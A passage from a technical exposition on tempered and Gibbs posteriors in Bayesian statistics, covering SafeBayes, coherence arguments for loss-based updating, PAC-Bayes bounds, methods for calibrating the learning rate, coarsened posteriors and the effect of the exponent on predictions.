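The same reasoning partly explains the value of 0.4 in the regression experiment. If the variance is fixed at its best value, the noisy points have twice that variance, and the critical rate is one half. Grünwald and van Ommen saw the mixability gap rise sharply at about 0.5, and the next candidate below 0.5 in their list is 0.397. But their main runs left the variance free, so no positive exponent satisfies the condition over the whole model. With all coefficients at zero, the density at the easy points grows without limit as the variance shrinks. A lower limit on the variance would remove this obstacle.

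### What the theorems guarantee

Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove convergence for any η below the critical rate. They consider a parameter drawn from the power posterior and bound its expected squared distance from the best parameter:

expected squared distance ≤ C × expected information complexity

The distance adapts Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, to wrong models. The constant C is at most 1 when the exponent η is at most half the critical rate, and grows without limit as η approaches the critical rate. The information complexity has two parts. One is how much worse the posterior's parameters do on the training data, on average, than the best parameter does, per observation. The other is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, divided by ηn.

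For a regular model with d parameters, the information complexity is typically of order (d log n)/(ηn), so the bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. A needlessly small exponent loosens the bound, because the complexity grows as η falls. If the complexity is exactly proportional to 1/η, the bound is lowest when η is half the critical rate, and halving the critical rate doubles the number of observations needed for the same bound.

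Closeness in this distance does not by itself imply a low expected loss. A parameter might predict slightly better than the best one on almost every observation but have an enormous loss on one in a million, and a modest sample would probably include no such observation. Grünwald and Mehta exclude these cases with their witness condition, which requires a reasonable chance that a bad parameter's inferiority shows up in the data. Under this condition, they also bound the expected excess loss.

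These theorems take η as given, but the analyst does not know the critical rate. Grünwald's 2012 theorem covers an exponent chosen by SafeBayes. It guarantees that the posterior concentrates on the best distribution as n grows, if the prior gives enough weight to distributions near it. But the theorem requires a fixed limit on the ratio between any two of the model's densities, which rules out ordinary regression with normal noise. It also applies to the average of the posteriors computed after each observation, not to the final posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that both restrictions come from the proof technique, and in their experiments the averaging did not consistently help SafeBayes. The support for SafeBayes in the cases they tested is therefore experimental.

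### When the exponent has to shrink with the sample size

Some problems have no fixed critical rate above zero but still allow learning if η falls as data accumulate. The Bernstein condition measures how hard such a problem is. Let L be the excess loss of a parameter on one observation, meaning its loss minus the best parameter's. The condition requires constants B and κ, with κ between 0 and 1, such that for every parameter

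average of L² ≤ B × (average of L)^κ.

Replacing the average of L² with the variance of L gives the same convergence rates. When κ = 1, a parameter that is only slightly worse than the best one on average must also have an excess loss that varies little, so it takes little data to tell that the parameter is worse. Relatively finite variance, an assumption in the theory of the learning coefficient, has the κ = 1 form. With a smaller κ, the excess loss of a nearly optimal parameter can vary widely, so it can take more data to rule out that the parameter only looks good by chance.

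For bounded losses, van Erven and colleagues prove that the Bernstein condition is equivalent, up to constants, to a relaxed central condition that allows an error ε:

average of e^(−ηL) ≤ e^(ηε)

When κ = 1, no error is needed and a fixed exponent is enough. For smaller κ, *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) derives the error. At small η, the left side is at most e^(ηε), where ε = ηBx^κ − x and x is the average excess loss. This ε is largest at x = (ηBκ)^(1/(1−κ)), so the error is proportional to η^(1/(1−κ)). With κ = 1/2 and B = 1, the error is η²/4.

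The best exponent balances this error against the complexity term, which for a simple model is about 1/(ηn). Setting the two equal gives

η ≈ n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)), with an excess loss of about n^(−1/(2−κ)).

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this means:

| κ | Exponent η | η at n = 10,000 | Excess loss | Excess loss at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | constant | 1/n | 0.0001 |
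| 1/2 | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 | n^(−2/3) | 0.002 |
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |

Grünwald and Mehta extend these rates to unbounded losses that satisfy the witness condition. The central and Bernstein conditions are not equivalent for unbounded losses, and van Erven and colleagues give examples in which either holds without the other. Heavy tails are one cause, because the central condition can fail at every exponent if extreme outcomes are too common. Grünwald and Mehta use a weaker condition for such data, and their bound holds only on average over samples instead of with high probability.

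An analyst could avoid estimating η by letting it decrease slowly with n, since it would eventually fall below any fixed critical rate. Syring and Martin (2022), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, recommend this for typical problems, because how small a constant η must be depends on unknown features of the true distribution, and a slow decrease hardly affects the rate of concentration. However, this doesn't guarantee that η is small enough at a particular sample size, and it makes the posterior steadily wider than one with a fixed exponent.

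### Later tests

de Heide and colleagues studied generalized linear models, a family that includes linear regression, logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson regression for counts. They prove that the central condition holds at some positive η if the outcomes have exponentially small tails, the model contains the true average outcome for every input, and some technical limits on the model hold. The noise can then be badly misspecified, but the regression curve cannot.

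Their first experiment uses the easy points again, with sine and cosine waves as predictors and a lasso prior, which pulls small coefficients strongly towards zero. In Grünwald and van Ommen's version of the problem, this prior had been enough to stop ordinary Bayes from fitting the noise. With waves as predictors and 50 observations, ordinary Bayes fitted the noise again, while an exponent of 0.25 gave a nearly flat curve, as it should. The horseshoe, a more recent prior that shrinks small coefficients but leaves large ones alone, also did much worse than SafeBayes. A prior that favours simple curves is therefore not a dependable substitute for tempering, although the lasso prior failed only after the predictors changed.

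A similar experiment with logistic regression is weaker evidence. De Heide and colleagues set the exponent η to 0.125 instead of learning it, and the best coefficients were all zero, where they had centred the prior. That setup would favour any method that shrinks harder towards the prior. They also note that an exponent above one works best when the best coefficients are far from the prior's centre. SafeBayes as published only tries exponents up to one, so it cannot find such a value.

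On real data the gains were small. de Heide and colleagues returned to the Seattle and London data from De Heide's thesis and measured the mean squared error on held-out data:

| Method | Seattle temperature | London nitrogen dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso prior with SafeBayes | 6.04 | 1142 |
| Lasso prior, ordinary Bayes | 6.16 | 1201 |
| Horseshoe prior, ordinary Bayes | 6.53 | 1169 |

SafeBayes chose an exponent below one in both cases. With the same prior, it reduced the squared error by 2% for Seattle and 5% for London. For Seattle, this lowered the typical error from 2.48 to 2.46 degrees Celsius. Tempering can therefore help on data not designed to make Bayes fail, but the effect here is far smaller than the threefold error in the simulations.

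In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with other ways of choosing η, mainly by how often the resulting intervals contain the true value (their coverage). By that standard, a method that tunes η directly for coverage tended to do best, and in some examples the model was too wrong for any choice of η to help. SafeBayes chooses η to give good predictions from single parameters, so its intervals need not have the right width.

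### Costs

SafeBayes needs a new posterior for every candidate exponent and every observation, so 25 candidates and 1,000 observations require 25,000 posteriors. Linear regression with standard priors has exact formulas for them, but most other models need a separate simulation for each one. De Heide and colleagues call the algorithm "computationally very slow" and suggest cross-validation as a possible replacement, though without a guarantee that it finds an exponent below the critical rate. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation, it worked well with squared error as the score but very badly with log-loss.

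The result also depends on the order of the data, even when the model treats the observations as interchangeable. In the two-coin model with equal prior weights and η = 1, the ordinary total for two heads and two tails is 3.35 nats in any order. The SafeBayes total is 3.79 if both heads come first and 3.90 if heads and tails alternate, starting with heads. Early observations can have an especially large effect, because the posterior is still close to the prior and gives weight to many parameters that predict badly. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest giving the first few outcomes less weight.

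The chosen exponent can change as data arrive. Suppose SafeBayes selects 0.5 after 100 observations and 0.4 after 200. The analyst then has to recompute the whole posterior from the prior, using 0.4 for all 200 observations. Updating the earlier posterior with only the new observations would leave the first 100 with a weight of 0.5 and the second 100 with a weight of 0.4.

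## Updating beliefs by a loss function: Bissiri, Holmes and Walker

The argument so far for a small exponent is that it gives better results when the model is wrong. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, ask what a posterior means in that situation. Bayes' rule revises beliefs about the parameter value that generated the data, but when the model is wrong no such value exists, so it is unclear what the beliefs are about. They propose that the beliefs should be about the value that is best for a stated purpose, and that a loss function is enough to define that value.

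A loss function gives each parameter value θ a penalty on each observation x. The target is the value with the smallest expected loss under the true distribution, which the analyst does not need to know. If the loss is the absolute error |x − θ|, the target is the median of the true distribution. If it is log-loss under some model, the target is the KL-nearest parameter. Bissiri and colleagues argue that the only coherent way to update a prior for the target is

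posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−η × total loss of θ on the data).

This is the Gibbs posterior. With log-loss it is the power posterior, and with log-loss and η = 1 it is ordinary Bayes.

Suppose we want to know the median distance patients travel to a clinic. Three patients travelled 1, 2 and 10 km, and the prior gives equal probability to a median of 2 km and a median of 4 km. The absolute errors add up to 9 for 2 km and 11 for 4 km. With η = 1, the posterior odds on 2 km are e², or about 7.4, to one. The calculation uses no probability distribution for the distances.

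Updating beliefs by a loss function can save a lot of modelling. Bissiri and colleagues searched 15,608 genetic markers on one chromosome for any associated with survival in 918 patients with colon cancer. A conventional Bayesian analysis would need a model of how the risk of death changes over time, which did not interest them. Their loss uses only the order in which patients died, so they could leave that model out.

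### How the argument works

The argument treats the choice of a posterior as a decision. Each candidate distribution ν has a cost with two parts:

cost of ν = η × (average total loss of a parameter drawn from ν) + KL(ν, prior)

The first part is low if ν favours parameters that fit the data, and the second is low if ν stays close to the prior.

The Gibbs posterior has the lowest cost. We can see this by writing the cost as

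cost of ν = KL(ν, Gibbs posterior) − ln(prior average of exp(−η × total loss)).

The last term is the same for every ν. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when ν is the Gibbs posterior, so the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimizer. With log-loss and η = 1, the minimum value is the free energy.

The first part uses the average loss because standard decision theory compares uncertain options by their expected loss. The second part uses KL divergence because the update must be coherent. If the data arrive in two batches, updating on the first and then using the result as the prior for the second should give the same posterior as updating on both at once. Bissiri and colleagues prove that KL divergence is the only member of a standard family of divergences that guarantees this.

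A small example shows how another divergence fails. Two parameter values have equal prior probability, and each batch adds a loss of 1 to the second and nothing to the first. The table gives the posterior probability of the first value when η = 1, under the KL penalty and under the same penalty with its arguments swapped.

| Penalty | After one batch | After two batches, one at a time | After two batches, at once |
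|---|---|---|---|
| KL(ν, prior) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| KL(prior, ν) | 0.707 | 0.841 | 0.809 |

Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, give another proof, a short one for a finite set of parameter values that does not use divergences. They assume that the posterior depends only on the prior and the losses, that a higher loss lowers a value's probability, and that equal losses for all values leave the prior unchanged. They also assume that ruling out some values before updating gives the same result as ruling them out afterward.

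If values B and C have the same loss, the data leave the odds between them unchanged. For any third value A, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so the data must multiply A's odds against B and against C by the same factor, even if those odds started out very different. The factor therefore depends only on the difference in loss. The two-batch requirement makes the factor for a difference of l + h equal to the factor for l times the factor for h. The only decreasing functions with this property have the form e^(−ηl) for some positive η, which the proof does not determine.

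### How strong the premises are

Some statisticians drop the two-batch requirement. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022) treat the loss, the penalty for leaving the prior and the set of permitted distributions as three separate choices. Jewson describes their approach as a way to handle wrong priors and limited computing power as well as wrong models. A different penalty can, for instance, reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior. However, the posterior may then depend on how the analyst divides the data into batches, as in the second row of the table. This matters much more to someone who will keep updating than to someone who analyses a data set once.

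A less obvious premise is that the data affect the posterior only through the loss. In a normal model with variance 1, the total loss is n(x̄ − θ)²/2 plus a term that does not involve θ, so the posterior depends on the data only through the sample size and the average. A sample with variance 4 gives the same posterior as a sample of the same size and average with variance 1, although its average has twice the standard error. Coherence therefore does not ensure that the posterior has the correct width. The analyst can account for the sample's variance through η, but an η estimated from the data changes when the second batch arrives. Updating on the two batches in turn then no longer gives the same posterior as updating on them together, so the argument strictly supports only an η fixed in advance.

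The KL-nearest parameter may also be a poor target. Log-loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation goes to zero, so a few extreme observations can move that parameter a long way. Suppose 99% of the observations are centred on 0 and the other 1% are recording errors at 100. The KL-nearest normal mean is then 1, whatever the exponent. For such cases, Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, recommend losses derived from other measures of the distance between the model and the truth. One such measure, the density power divergence, gives a loss with an upper limit for any single observation. They change the measure of fit to the data but keep the KL penalty for leaving the prior, whereas Knoblauch and colleagues allow both to change.

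### The same formula from error bounds

Researchers in machine learning reached the Gibbs posterior without any argument about beliefs. PAC-Bayes theory, short for "probably approximately correct" Bayes, gives upper limits on the expected loss of a parameter drawn at random from a distribution ν. A standard bound by Catoni applies to losses between 0 and 1. For any η fixed in advance, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every ν at once:

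expected loss ≤ average loss on the data + (KL(ν, prior) + ln(1/δ))/(ηn) + η/8

Both losses here are averages over ν. For a given η, the Gibbs posterior minimizes the bound, because the terms that depend on ν are the earlier objective divided by ηn. Grünwald and Mehta's information complexity differs from this scaled objective only by a term that does not depend on ν.

η balances two terms in the bound, which is lowest at η = √(8K/n), where K = KL(ν, prior) + ln(1/δ). With K = 5 and n = 10,000, η is about 0.063. This exponent falls as 1/√n, as it did in the hardest case covered by the Bernstein condition.

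Bissiri and colleagues reply that a distribution does not represent beliefs just because it minimizes an upper bound. That is fair, but the bound holds whether or not one accepts the coherence argument, and it gives a reason to prefer one exponent to another.

### Why the loss needs a scale

Multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change where its minimum is, but it changes the Gibbs posterior. If we measure the distances to the clinic in metres instead of kilometres, the total errors are 9,000 and 11,000, and at η = 1 the odds rise from e² to e²⁰⁰⁰. The exponent η has to compensate for the choice of units, so we have to set it ourselves.

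Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, an earlier version of the paper, show how much can depend on the choice of η. They grouped sixteen southern US states by their Republican vote in 18 presidential elections, using a squared-error loss. They set η by deciding how strongly a result at a given significance level should change their beliefs. Raising that level from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced η from 0.0036 to 0.0012. If the prior odds are even, dividing η by three turns posterior odds of 1,000 to one into 10 to one, although they call η "quite stable".

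Log-loss seems to avoid the problem, since a change of units adds the same constant to every parameter's loss. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) say that log-loss leaves nothing to calibrate even if the model is wrong. Holmes and Walker took the opposite view in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017), where they say that misspecification does introduce a free exponent.

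The later view is more convincing. Suppose two analysts estimate the same mean using normal models, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. Apart from a constant, the first analyst's loss is four times the second's, so at η = 1 and with a flat prior, the first analyst's interval is half as wide. If neither claims to know the true variance, the coherence argument doesn't favour either interval.

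The earlier example with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4 shows how much η matters. The table gives the results for 100 observations and a flat prior.

| η | Half-width of the 95% interval | How often it contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.139 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.196 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 0.392 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.620 | 99.8% |

At η = 1/4, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.2, the same as the standard error of the sample average.

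### Why one number cannot correct several parameters

The general version of this calculation compares two matrices. Let J be the average curvature of the loss at the target, and let G be the average of its squared slope. With several parameters, J contains the second derivatives of the loss, and G contains the products of its first derivatives. In large samples,

covariance of the Gibbs posterior ≈ J⁻¹/(ηn)

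covariance of the estimate ≈ J⁻¹GJ⁻¹/n.

The estimate here is the parameter value that minimizes the total loss on the data. Its covariance is called a "sandwich" because G lies between two copies of J⁻¹. If the loss is log-loss and the model is correct, G equals J, and the two covariances agree at η = 1. In the example with one mean, J is 1 and G is 4, so the covariances agree at η = J/G = 1/4.

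With several parameters, a single η can make the covariances agree only if G is a multiple of J. Suppose we estimate two unrelated means, assuming a variance of 1 for each, when the true variances are 4 and 1. The 95% interval for the first mean needs η = 1/4, and the interval for the second needs η = 1. If we use 1/4 for both, the second interval is twice as wide as it should be and contains its true mean 99.99% of the time. If we use 1 for both, the first interval contains its true mean only 67% of the time. As Jewson notes, some newer methods reshape the log-likelihood so that the posterior's covariance matches the sandwich covariance in every direction. They use a full matrix of corrections instead of a single exponent.

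### Ways of setting the scale

SafeBayes chooses the exponent by predictive loss. Three other methods match the posterior to different standards.

Holmes and Walker compare two experimenters. One trusts the model, uses ordinary Bayes and expects data from the KL-nearest distribution. The other does not trust the model, uses the exponent η and expects data from the true distribution. Holmes and Walker set η so that both expect to gain the same amount of information from a single observation. They measure information by the squared slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. In the example with one mean, this gives

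η² = (1 + m)/(4 + m),

where m is the average squared distance between the true mean and a value drawn from the prior. The result lies between 0.5, for a prior concentrated at the truth, and 1, for a very wide prior. It never reaches the 0.25 that gives the correct width.

In one of their simulations, where the true variance is 5 and the prior variance is 100, the formula gives an η of about 0.98, but a posterior of the correct width requires 0.2. They report that their posterior was closer to the correct one than a posterior based on another measure of information, but both are nearly the same as the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Matching information is a coherent aim, but it does not ensure accurate intervals.

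Lyddon and colleagues match the sandwich covariance more directly. In *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017), they give the observations random positive weights, find the parameter with the lowest weighted loss, and repeat this many times. In large samples, the spread of the results is the sandwich covariance. This procedure, the loss-likelihood bootstrap, has no place for a prior, so they use it only to set η. Their exponent makes the Gibbs posterior contain as much information in total as the bootstrap, where the total is the sum of the precisions of the parameters:

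η = trace(JG⁻¹J)/trace(J)

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The formula gives exactly 1/4 for the single mean. For the two means it gives (1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.625, and the two intervals then contain the true values 78% and 99% of the time.

Syring and Martin aim for coverage itself. Their method, from *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015), treats the observed data as if they were the whole population:

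1. Draw new samples from the observed data, with replacement.
2. Compute the Gibbs posterior for each new sample with the current η, and find its 95% region.
3. Count how often the region contains the estimate from the original data.
4. Raise η if this happens more than 95% of the time, lower it if it happens less often, and repeat.

*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) gives the recommended settings as 200 new samples and a stopping rule of one part in 200. Twenty rounds would therefore require computing 4,000 posteriors, most of them by simulation. The search can also be slow if it starts from a poor value. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) speeds up the calculation by replacing the new samples with random weights on the original observations.

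With more than one parameter, the choice of η depends on which region the analyst wants to calibrate. For the two means, calibrating the interval for the first gives η = 1/4. Calibrating the joint region gives about 0.36, and the intervals for the first and second means then contain the true values 90% and 99.9% of the time, respectively. In *Gibbs posterior inference on multivariate quantiles* (2020), the calibrated joint region roughly matches the correct one in its widest direction, so it is too large in the others. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) acknowledges that with a wrong model "we have to choose which battles we want to win".

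| Method | What it matches | η for one mean (variance 4) | η for two means (variances 4 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes and Walker | Expected information from one observation | 0.5 to 1 | 0.63 to 1 |
| Lyddon and colleagues | Total information in the bootstrap | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Syring and Martin, joint region | Coverage of the joint region | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Syring and Martin, first mean only | Coverage of one interval | 0.25 | 0.25 |

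Syring and Martin's method tended to give the best coverage in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, and its advantage held across sample sizes and degrees of misspecification.

Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2025) interpret the exponent using a quasi-likelihood, which specifies only how the mean depends on the parameters and, up to an unknown factor φ, how the variance depends on the mean. The resulting posterior is a power posterior with η = 1/φ. For the single normal mean, φ is 4 and η is again 1/4. In a Poisson model for counts, the variance equals the mean, so φ is the ratio of the actual variance to the mean.

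Holmes and Walker simulated counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. The quasi-likelihood exponent is 3.33/14.44, or 0.23, while their formula gives about 0.68. With the larger exponent, a 95% interval would contain the true mean about 74% of the time.

Under the quasi-likelihood assumption, G equals φ times J, which is the condition for a single exponent to correct every parameter. This assumption is weaker than a full model, but it can still be false. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression data, for example, the mean is zero everywhere but the noise variance changes from point to point, so the variance cannot be φ times a function of the mean.

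### Coarsening: allowing for errors in the data

The methods above all aim at the parameter with the smallest expected loss. Miller and Dunson instead want to learn the parameter value that generated ideal data. They suppose that these data follow the model exactly and that the recorded data differ from them by small errors. Ordinary Bayes assumes that the ideal and recorded data are identical, while Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior assumes only that the two are close.

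The two samples are close if the KL divergence between their distributions is below a limit. The analyst does not know how large the errors are, so the limit is random and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The resulting posterior is hard to compute exactly but is close to the power posterior described earlier, with exponent 1/(1 + n/a).

Estimating the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1 shows where this exponent comes from. The average of n error-free observations varies around θ with variance 1/n. Suppose systematic errors make the recorded average vary around the error-free one with variance 1/a, which does not shrink as data accumulate. The recorded average then varies around θ with variance 1/n + 1/a, so it is as informative as an average of na/(n + a) error-free observations. Dividing this number by n gives the exponent. With a = 100, which corresponds to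 a systematic error of about 0.1, ten observations count as about 9, a hundred as 50, and ten thousand as about 99.

The exponent therefore falls roughly as a/n in large samples, and the posterior never shrinks to a point. This makes sense if the data contain an error that does not average out. It would be a mistake if the analyst wanted the KL-nearest parameter, since more data give a more precise estimate of that value.

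The reverse mistake is also possible. In Miller and Dunson's example of a fair coin with recording errors, an exponent calibrated for coverage gives an interval that contains the recorded proportion of heads, 0.51, as often as it should. In a large sample, that interval excludes 0.50, the coin's actual probability of heads. The choice between calibration and coarsening depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the recorded data or the process behind them. The analyst cannot make this choice, or determine the value of a, from the data alone.

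### Guarantees for exponents chosen from the data

Most theorems about power posteriors treat the exponent as a constant, but in practice analysts estimate it. Ray and colleagues proved in January 2026 that the exponent can depend on the data in any way, provided its ratio to some non-random sequence approaches one. That sequence may shrink to zero, so the two limits mentioned earlier also apply to exponents chosen from the data. The exponent must shrink more slowly than 1/n for the normal approximation to hold, and more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior mean to track the maximum-likelihood estimate.

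Estimating a normal mean shows why the second limit is stricter. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and 10,000 observations with noise variance 1 have an average of 0.5. The standard error of that average is 0.01.

| η | Observations count as | Posterior standard deviation | Shift of the posterior mean towards the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/4) = 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.0005 |
| n^(−1/2) = 0.01 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
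| n^(−3/4) = 0.001 | 10 | 0.302 | 0.045 |

In general, the shift is proportional to 1/(ηn), while the standard error is proportional to 1/√n. At η = 1/√n, both shrink at the same rate, and the shift stays at about half a standard error as n grows. If the exponent η shrinks faster than 1/√n, the shift eventually becomes much larger than the standard error. Ray and colleagues saw the same three patterns in a simulated logistic regression with exponents proportional to these three powers of n.

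In all three rows, the shift is small compared with the posterior's standard deviation, so the threshold near 1/√n matters more for reporting the posterior mean as an estimate than for reporting an interval. In models that meet the theorem's conditions, an exponent of 1/log n passes both thresholds, but that does not settle whether using it counts as updating beliefs. Miller and Dunson's exponent fails both thresholds, as they intend.

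The theorem's conditions include a fixed number of parameters, a unique maximum-likelihood estimate and a log-likelihood that curves downward in every direction around that estimate. Neural networks generally don't meet the last two.

Ray and colleagues also tested common methods for choosing the exponent. They simulated a linear regression with three predictors and fitted a model that omitted one of them. The omitted predictor acts as extra noise and raises the variance from 1 to 2, so an exponent of one half would give intervals of the correct width. The exponents chosen by SafeBayes and by leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error settled near a constant as the sample grew.

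When they scored the full Bayesian forecast by log-loss in leave-one-out cross-validation, the chosen exponent fell as 1/n, which is too fast for either guarantee to hold. This is probably because the model fixes the noise variance at 1, so the forecast can match the true variance of 2 only if the coefficients stay uncertain. That requires the effective sample size ηn to stay near one as n grows. The extra uncertainty improves the forecast, but the posterior gains almost no information about the coefficients from the data.

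Splitting the data into training and test sets gave unstable results. In about half of the large samples, the best exponent was effectively infinite, which reduces the posterior to the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the rest, the best exponent shrank towards zero roughly as n^(−0.6). Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior in such cases behaves like a random choice between a single point and a normal distribution.

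The methods also selected different exponents on real data. Ray and colleagues predicted the wages of 28,155 men in a 1988 US survey from their education, ethnicity and work experience, and repeated the analysis without some of these predictors. SafeBayes, which cannot select an exponent above 1, nearly always selected one close to 1. Cross-validation of the full Bayesian forecast always selected an infinite exponent. In random subsamples of 5,000 men, the posterior means were stable, but an infinite exponent gives intervals of zero width, while an exponent of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian intervals.

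## The case against tempering down: unchanged predictions, better models and cold posteriors

Lowering the exponent below one does not correct a wrong model, so sceptics argue that the analyst should look for a better one. Theorems also show that the exponent hardly affects predictions once the posterior has settled near one parameter value. In Bayesian neural networks, the exponents that predict best are often above one, but SafeBayes only tries exponents up to one.

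### Replacing the model

In the regression experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen, the only false assumption was that the noise variance is constant. Suppose we give a separate variance to the observations whose predictors are all zero. At those points every model predicts its intercept and the outcome is always zero, so these observations fix the intercept at zero and carry no information about the other coefficients. The remaining observations satisfy all the model's assumptions. Ordinary Bayes should then do about as well as it did when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the observations with all-zero predictors.

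A better model can also learn more from the same data than the original model can with any exponent. Suppose we estimate a mean from 100 observations, 50 with variance 1 and 50 with variance 100, and we know which are which. A model with constant noise estimates the average variance, 50.5, and weights all the observations equally, so its 95% interval has a half-width of 1.39. A model with a separate variance for each group gives the precise observations more weight, which reduces the half-width to 0.28. The constant-noise model would need about 25 times as much data to match that. But its wider interval still contains the true mean 95% of the time, so calibrating η for coverage gives η = 1 and doesn't reveal that the model is wrong.

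In their reply, Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as partly a check on the model. It selects an exponent well below one only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, so a small exponent is a warning, although it doesn't show which assumption failed. The fault stays hidden only if the analyst reports the tempered posterior without investigating further.

Jewson accepts that a better model would remove many of the problems, but he says it may have less structure, have parameters that are harder to interpret, and need more computation. The new model may also be wrong. Statisticians who worry about outliers often replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which gives extreme values more probability. Gagnon and Hayashi found regressions in which even those tails were too light to remove the influence of outliers, and Jewson describes a later distribution with still heavier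 tails. Statisticians usually check whether such choices matter with a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the analysis under slightly different models. Jewson notes that this is hard when the models' parameters do not correspond.

Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) defends tempering as a way to express a belief that the model is wrong. That defence works best for faults the analyst suspects but can't describe. When the analyst can identify the fault and easily model it, as in both examples above, the sceptics of tempering are right.

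### Predictions from a concentrated posterior

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) studies how the exponent η affects the Bayesian forecast. In the first experiment, they drew samples from a standard normal distribution, fitted a normal model with the correct variance, and varied η from 0.01 to 100. They repeated this 1,000 times at each sample size n. The forecast's distance from the true distribution was almost the same at every η above a threshold, and the threshold appeared to shrink as 1/√n.

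They measured distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their main theorem compares the Bayesian forecast with the plug-in forecast, which uses only the maximum-likelihood estimate. The argument has four steps:

1. The posterior puts all but a tiny share of its probability within a small distance ε of the KL-nearest parameter. This is an assumption, and ε shrinks as n grows.
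2. Parameters that close to the KL-nearest one make nearly the same predictions as it does. This is also an assumption, and regular models satisfy it.
3. An average of forecasts that are all close to one distribution is itself close to that distribution.
4. The maximum-likelihood estimate also approaches the KL-nearest parameter, so the two forecasts approach each other.

The exponent η affects the result only through the share of probability left outside the small region, which is at most about exp(−Cηnε²) for some constant C. The result therefore holds for all exponents between any two fixed positive limits, even if the model is wrong. McLatchie and colleagues prove a similar result for KL divergence and extend the theory to exponents that shrink with n, but no faster than log(n)/n.

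We can calculate the effect exactly for the normal mean. The table assumes 100 observations, a flat prior and a model variance of 1. It shows the forecast's expected log-loss minus the expected log-loss of the KL-nearest distribution, in nats per new observation. The column for a true variance of 1 comes from a formula by McLatchie and colleagues, and the other columns come from the same calculation.

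| η | True variance 1 | True variance 4 | True variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | −0.116 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.018 | 0.0016 |
| infinite | 0.0050 | 0.020 | 0.0013 |

If the model is correct, any exponent from 1 upwards gives almost the same log-loss. A small exponent helps when the true variance is 4, because the model's forecast is too narrow and the small exponent adds uncertainty about the mean. When the true variance is 1/4, the forecast is already too wide, so a large exponent helps by removing that uncertainty. With 10,000 observations, the spread in the middle column, where the true variance is 4, falls from 0.136 to 0.0015 nats. The KL-nearest distribution is still 0.807 nats from the truth, and more data do not reduce this gap. Correcting the variance would therefore improve the forecast far more than choosing the best exponent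 in the table.

These theorems do not cover neural networks, and McLatchie and colleagues say that such networks never meet their assumptions. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, quote a result by Watanabe that allows for irregular models as well as wrong ones. For large n, averaged over training sets,

expected log-loss ≈ log-loss of the KL-nearest parameter + [(λ − ν)/η + ν]/n.

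Here λ is the learning coefficient and ν is the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. For the normal mean, λ is 1/2 and ν is half the true variance. These values closely reproduce the table except at η = 0.1, where the approximation is rougher. In a correct regular model, λ and ν are equal, so the exponent η cancels. In a neural network, nobody knows how ν depends on η. λ and ν may also be large, so the effect may not be small even after dividing by n.

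### When the exponent still affects predictions

The theorem does not contradict the regression experiment, because it assumes that the posterior concentrates, which did not happen there. McLatchie and colleagues ran a similar regression in which half the outcomes were close to zero regardless of the predictors. They used five predictors instead of 50 or 100, and the effect of the exponent faded as the sample grew. Tempering can therefore improve predictions when there is little data relative to the model's size, but the benefit shrinks once the posterior concentrates.

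In small samples, the best exponent depends on the prior. When McLatchie and colleagues centred a narrow prior on the true mean, small exponents clearly predicted better while there were few data, because they gave more weight to the prior. An infinite exponent can also predict badly in small samples. If a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, there is about a 1% chance that five tosses all land tails. The plug-in forecast then gives heads a probability of zero, so its log-loss is infinite if a later toss lands heads.

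The theorem doesn't cover Miller and Dunson's coarsened posteriors either, because they never concentrate. Their forecasts still depend on the tolerance, even in very large samples.

### Choosing the exponent by predictive score

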